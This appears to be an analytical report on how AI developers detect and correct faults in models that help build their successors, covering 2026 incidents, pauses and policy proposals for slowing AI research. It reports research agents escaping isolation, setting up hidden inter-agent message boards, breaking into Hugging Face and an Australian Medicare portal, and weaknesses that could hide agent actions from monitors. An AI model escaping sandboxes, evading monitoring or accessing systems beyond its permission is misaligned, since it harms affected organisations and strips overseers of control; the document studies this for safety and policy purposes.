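The difference matters if a company's safety rules depend on the result. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said in early November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy. That analysis could supply some of the missing detail, but it would not be independent.

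Outsiders have similar trouble checking whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date of its next large training run and the delay it announced at the end of November, so nobody outside the company can confirm the dates. The article accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

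METR's study was mainly about speed. The summary of its data that Mowshowitz reproduces includes much of what Chan and colleagues want companies to track, such as staff numbers, computing power, surveys and spending on agents. It does not list how many AI errors got past human reviewers, or whether researchers could explain the work they had approved. A finding that research is twice as fast suggests that people have more to oversee, but it cannot show how much of it they understand. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Those evaluators could start to measure understanding by running comprehension audits on a random sample of each company's research.

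## Whether a detected error can be corrected in time

People who detect a fault in a model still have to correct it before that model helps build the next one. They have to find the cause, choose a remedy, apply it, and confirm that it worked. A wrong diagnosis can waste the later steps, because a remedy for the wrong cause leaves the fault in place.

### Two faults that people found late

OpenAI had trouble with several of these steps before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model. The company meant the agents to work separately, and for many training tasks it gave them no internet access. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal system. Agents began using the system as a message board, and by 26 May one had reached the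 internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage of the incident did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

In early July the agents' activity overloaded the shared system and caused an outage. The security team blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, which incidentally erased the message board. On 8 July, the day of the rebuild, agents got back onto the internet and started a new board. The team had treated the problem as a weakness in one piece of software, which it partly was, but the model had also learned to look for such weaknesses, and nobody had yet tried to change that.

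The agents broke into Hugging Face over the following days. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The next day, OpenAI connected the alert to the attack.

OpenAI looked for the cause in its training records only after that. During one training run that contributed to the model, agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often, and the training had reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents had also become more common. The evaluation that set off the attack contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible.

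OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because the company used what it learned from this incident to make the monitor better at detecting the same behaviour. In July its monitoring did not cover these evaluations.

The other incident did less harm but took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

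| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June (18 June in the United States) |
| Discovery | 19 July, after early signs in late May | By 12 August, in a review of billions of past runs |
| Disclosure | 21 July (Hugging Face had announced an attack on 16 July) | 10 September, by email to the Australian agency |
| Remedy | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July and later quarantined the model | The agency began checking the report on 14 September, and the minister later asked for the data to move to a safer platform |

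OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion and another 29 to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI said it spent the second period "validating and investigating the facts". The company then emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Better tests of the model would not have shortened any of the delay after 12 August.

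OpenAI reacted much faster in September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. A monitor caught it, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI has also built Control Room, which can stop any research workload within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Frontier research models cannot run while Control Room is down. These measures greatly improve the response to faults that a monitor recognises as they happen, but they would not have helped with the Medicare intrusion, which nobody noticed until long after the agent had finished.

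### What developers can do about a fault

Retraining is the most direct remedy because it changes the model itself. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also began building training exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Both measures address causes OpenAI had found in its records. But retraining can also leave a fault in place and teach the model to hide it. In Anthropic's trial on ten known failures, agents could retrain models quickly because people had already built good tests for each failure.

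Some remedies change a model's behaviour without changing its dispositions. In an OpenAI test of how often a model attacks the systems around it during an evaluation, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Developers should use such protections, but the same model may misbehave again wherever someone leaves them out, as OpenAI did in the July evaluations.

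Developers can also edit a model's internal signals or parameters. This can be quicker than retraining, and it needs fewer examples if researchers already know which signals matter. But it can backfire. When Anthropic strengthened signals for calm, destructive actions became more common. An edit applies to one network, so if the next model starts from new parameters, researchers have to find the right edit again.

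Returning to an earlier model corrects a fault only if developers know when the fault began. Suppose a deviation starts at 0.1, grows by 30% per generation, and shows up in tests only when it reaches 1. Developers will detect it after nine generations. If they go back one generation, they get a model that passes the tests but still has a deviation of about 0.82. To remove the fault entirely, they would have to discard more than nine generations of work.

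Even then, the faulty model may have influenced things that remain in use, such as training data, tests and research findings. OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT's goblins, because GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. A developer who wants to be able to go back therefore needs a record of what each model contributed to later ones.

Redirecting the research changes which questions people and agents pursue. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment after the July attack. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and is transferring more than 100 other employees. Redirection may be the only remedy for a bias in what a laboratory studies, but it does not correct the models already in use, and its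 results may not show until the next generation of models. If a biased model helps choose the new questions, they may carry the same bias.

Pausing gives people time to use the other remedies but does not correct an error by itself. Researchers may also move their work elsewhere, as they did when OpenAI restricted Astra and other models took up most of the computing power.

The last step is to confirm that the correction worked. Before restarting training in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found several ways out, which the company fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

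METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year and found several more weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Both exercises tested the barriers around the models. In such a test, a model that has become less inclined to break out would look much the same as one that cannot find a way out.

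### Correcting from an old measurement

In the worked example from earlier sections, developers measured each deviation and corrected it at once. Suppose instead that finding and understanding a fault takes so long that they always work from the previous generation's measurement. The numbers are again only an illustration:

next deviation = g × (current deviation − k × previous deviation)

If g = 1.3 and k = 0.4, a deviation that starts at 1 first grows to 1.3, because developers have no earlier measurement to act on. It then falls to 1.17, 0.85, 0.49 and 0.20, and is almost zero after six generations. After that, it overshoots the target by up to 0.13, because developers are still responding to a deviation that has already shrunk. For example, they might train a model so hard against flattery that it becomes needlessly harsh. The overshoot soon starts to shrink, so the delay does little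 damage.

The delay matters much more when developers correct strongly. If they remove all of the current deviation, the model is on target after one correction. If they instead subtract all of the previous generation's deviation, the model is 1.2 units past the target after three generations, 3 units away on the side where it started after seven, and 4.2 units past the target after ten.

| Share removed each time (k) | Deviation after ten generations, current measurement | Deviation after ten generations, old measurement | Long-run result with the old measurement |
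|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 2.2 | Keeps growing |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.09 past the target | Shrinks towards zero |
| 0.80 | Almost 0 | 0.39 past the target | Swings from side to side, a little wider each time |
| 1.00 | 0 | 4.2 past the target | Swings much wider each time |

With an old measurement, the deviation shrinks in the long run only if k is between 1 − 1/g and 1/g. Suppose the deviation is multiplied by a constant λ each generation. The formula then becomes λ² − gλ + gk = 0, and both solutions for λ have magnitude below 1 only when k is in that range. For g = 1.3, the range is about 0.23 to 0.77. Below 0.23 the correction cannot keep up with growth, as before, and above 0.77 each correction overshoots by more than the last.

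Faster growth narrows the range of k that works. For g = 1.5 the range is 0.33 to 0.67, and at g = 2 the two limits meet at 0.5, so no strength of correction works once deviations double each generation. Even at k = 0.5, the deviation rises from 1 to 2, then 3, then 4, and keeps growing. With a current measurement, any k above 0.5 would be enough at this growth rate.

The relevant delay is the number of generations that pass before a fault is repaired, so faster research can make the same response time too slow. If finding and repairing a fault takes six months, the delay is one generation when models arrive every six months and two when they arrive every three. With a delay of two generations, the range of correction strengths that work for g = 1.3 shrinks to between 0.23 and 0.42, and no strength works once g reaches 1.5. This assumes that a deviation grows by the same factor per generation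 however quickly the generations arrive. If faster generations are also smaller steps, each might add less to the deviation, and faster research would hinder correction less.

These limits apply to developers who respond only to the old measurement. If they knew g, they could estimate the current deviation from that measurement and the corrections they had made since, then correct for the estimated deviation. This would require a reliable prediction of how the fault grows, and Millidge's critics say nobody has that kind of theory. The other way to avoid the limits is to keep each new model out of the research until people have measured and corrected it.

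### Decisions to stop or delay

Companies stopped or delayed work on frontier models at least four times in the second half of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could access the internet, then restored the work piece by piece. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

| Decision | What prompted it | State in early December |
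|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities | Ended in August |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training reached the internet | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra | The company wanted more time to meet its safety criteria | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
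| Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Anthropic set a higher standard for alignment and security | Still in force, until at least January |

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) explains why GPT-6.1 Astra was postponed and gives the date of the later release. It also reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described some unreleased models as harder to control in internal tests. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones, but neither had adopted such a policy for its whole next generation of models.

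The Anthropic delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. It was a precaution, not a response to a specific fault. Smaller experiments continue.

These decisions are good evidence that companies will slow down somewhat when they see a reason to. OpenAI's two pauses followed visible acts by agents. Nobody has yet reported a pause that followed a gradual change in values across a series of models, or in the questions a laboratory pursued. A pause over such a change is much harder to justify because no single event marks it.

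### The case for slowing down

If correcting an error takes longer than a generation, developers can correct errors faster or slow down the generations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down as well as steering. He thinks AI companies can make the risks very small by choosing well, but that they now have to move slowly enough to do so.

His proposals for American law include a waiting period after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During this period, the company could not use the model to make future models more capable. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. The rule is meant to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding, while allowing the ordinary uses of AI in research that Dean Ball defends. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version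 that exempts alignment, security and safety work.

A waiting period gives people a chance to act on a current measurement. The incidents of 2026 suggest that 14 days may be too short. OpenAI received its July alert 68 days after an agent left the first note for others, and it took up to 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion. A 90-day wait would have covered both delays, but a 60-day wait would have covered only the second. The comparison is rough because the events happened during training and testing, and people might look harder for faults during a formal wait. Still, it suggests that the length of the wait should depend on how long faults take to find.

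Others at the leading companies have made related proposals. According to Exame, Pachocki called on 22 November for a limit on how far the most powerful systems advance until people can reliably control them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. OpenAI has also committed to slow or stop developing systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, because it cannot assume that safety research will keep up.

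The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. People who disagree about whether a slowdown is needed yet could still sign it, since the tools would take time to build.

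*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the risks. It warns that years of progress could happen in months or less, faster than society could adapt. It acknowledges that this is very uncertain, but recommends that policymakers urgently learn more about how far companies have automated their research and develop ways to steer and constrain the process.

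Embedded evaluators, or auditors, could provide part of that view. These independent experts work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access, and check whether its safety measures are adequate and work as described. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company. They could shorten several steps of correction. An evaluator who sees a warning in May would not have to wait for a public report in August, and could check a repair before training restarts. Evaluators could also tell a government whether a company had kept to a waiting period.

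Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators can shorten a delay only if they can see the relevant work and someone is required to act on what they find. If they could inspect the work but not have it stopped, the company would still decide whether to stop it.

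Some critics think these measures fall far short. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which has modelled how much time each one would gain:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
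| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Both estimates assume that companies follow the rule throughout, and the estimate for the longer period also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland stresses that the figures for the waiting period are highly uncertain. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

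Lifland's model measures how much later powerful systems would arrive. That measure may understate how much a waiting period would help with correction, because people would check each model before it influenced the next, even if the whole series arrived only a few months later. This benefit depends on the checks finding errors. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years, not a few extra months. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would favor continuing as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

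### The case against slowing down

Amodei opposes a pause. He thinks it is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find that out. This objection is fair, given how uncertain the readings are. Mowshowitz also thinks Amodei should say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

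Even short delays can put AI companies at a competitive disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, six weeks is a large part of one company's lead over another. If all American companies had to wait 90 days, their order would stay the same, but they could lose between a quarter and half of a 6-to-12-month lead over China if the wait delayed them by its full length. Lifland's estimates suggest that repeated waits could use up somewhat more than that by the time AI automates most office work.

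A slowdown also works only if many companies take part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control, and quotes Anthropic's view that several leading laboratories in several countries would have to agree. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes that developers pause together whenever a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. This would reduce the penalty for the company that stops first, which is the main obstacle in Conitzer's model. Developers would still need evaluations they trust and a way to tell whether the others had stopped.

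The direct cost of correction is easier to estimate. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing power for OpenAI's investigation of the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI has not given a total, but says its new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". For a company in a close race, the delay probably costs more. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

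According to the same article, Anthropic has probably given up little so far. The company released new models in September and November while it prepared to delay one that customers had never seen. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but a stock index added the company that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. These facts count against the claim that safety is too expensive. They also suggest that Anthropic has not yet tested its willingness to accept a serious loss.

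Enforcement may be the hardest problem. Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt from its 14-day rule, and some work could improve both safety and capability. For example, if the new model designs training data that makes its successor better at detecting its own mistakes, the successor could become both more honest and a better programmer. A company under pressure could label most such projects as safety work without lying outright.

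Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not address the problem, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei therefore wants risk assessments before companies train frontier models or use them internally, and would let the government block either step if the risk were unacceptable. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over individual decisions, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. Mowshowitz says the assessments, which companies would write themselves, would also be easy to game.

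*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a survey in which researchers were sceptical about drawing clear red lines for automated research. One said that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger itself. Lifland favours limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research over setting capability thresholds. Such a limit would be concrete, since inspectors could count processors more easily than they could judge alignment, but a better algorithm might let a company make the same progress with fewer processors. A waiting period has a similar weakness if a company can avoid it by describing a much more capable model as a minor update. Embedded evaluators could challenge that description, provided they can see the company's own test results and report a dispute to somebody with the power to settle it.
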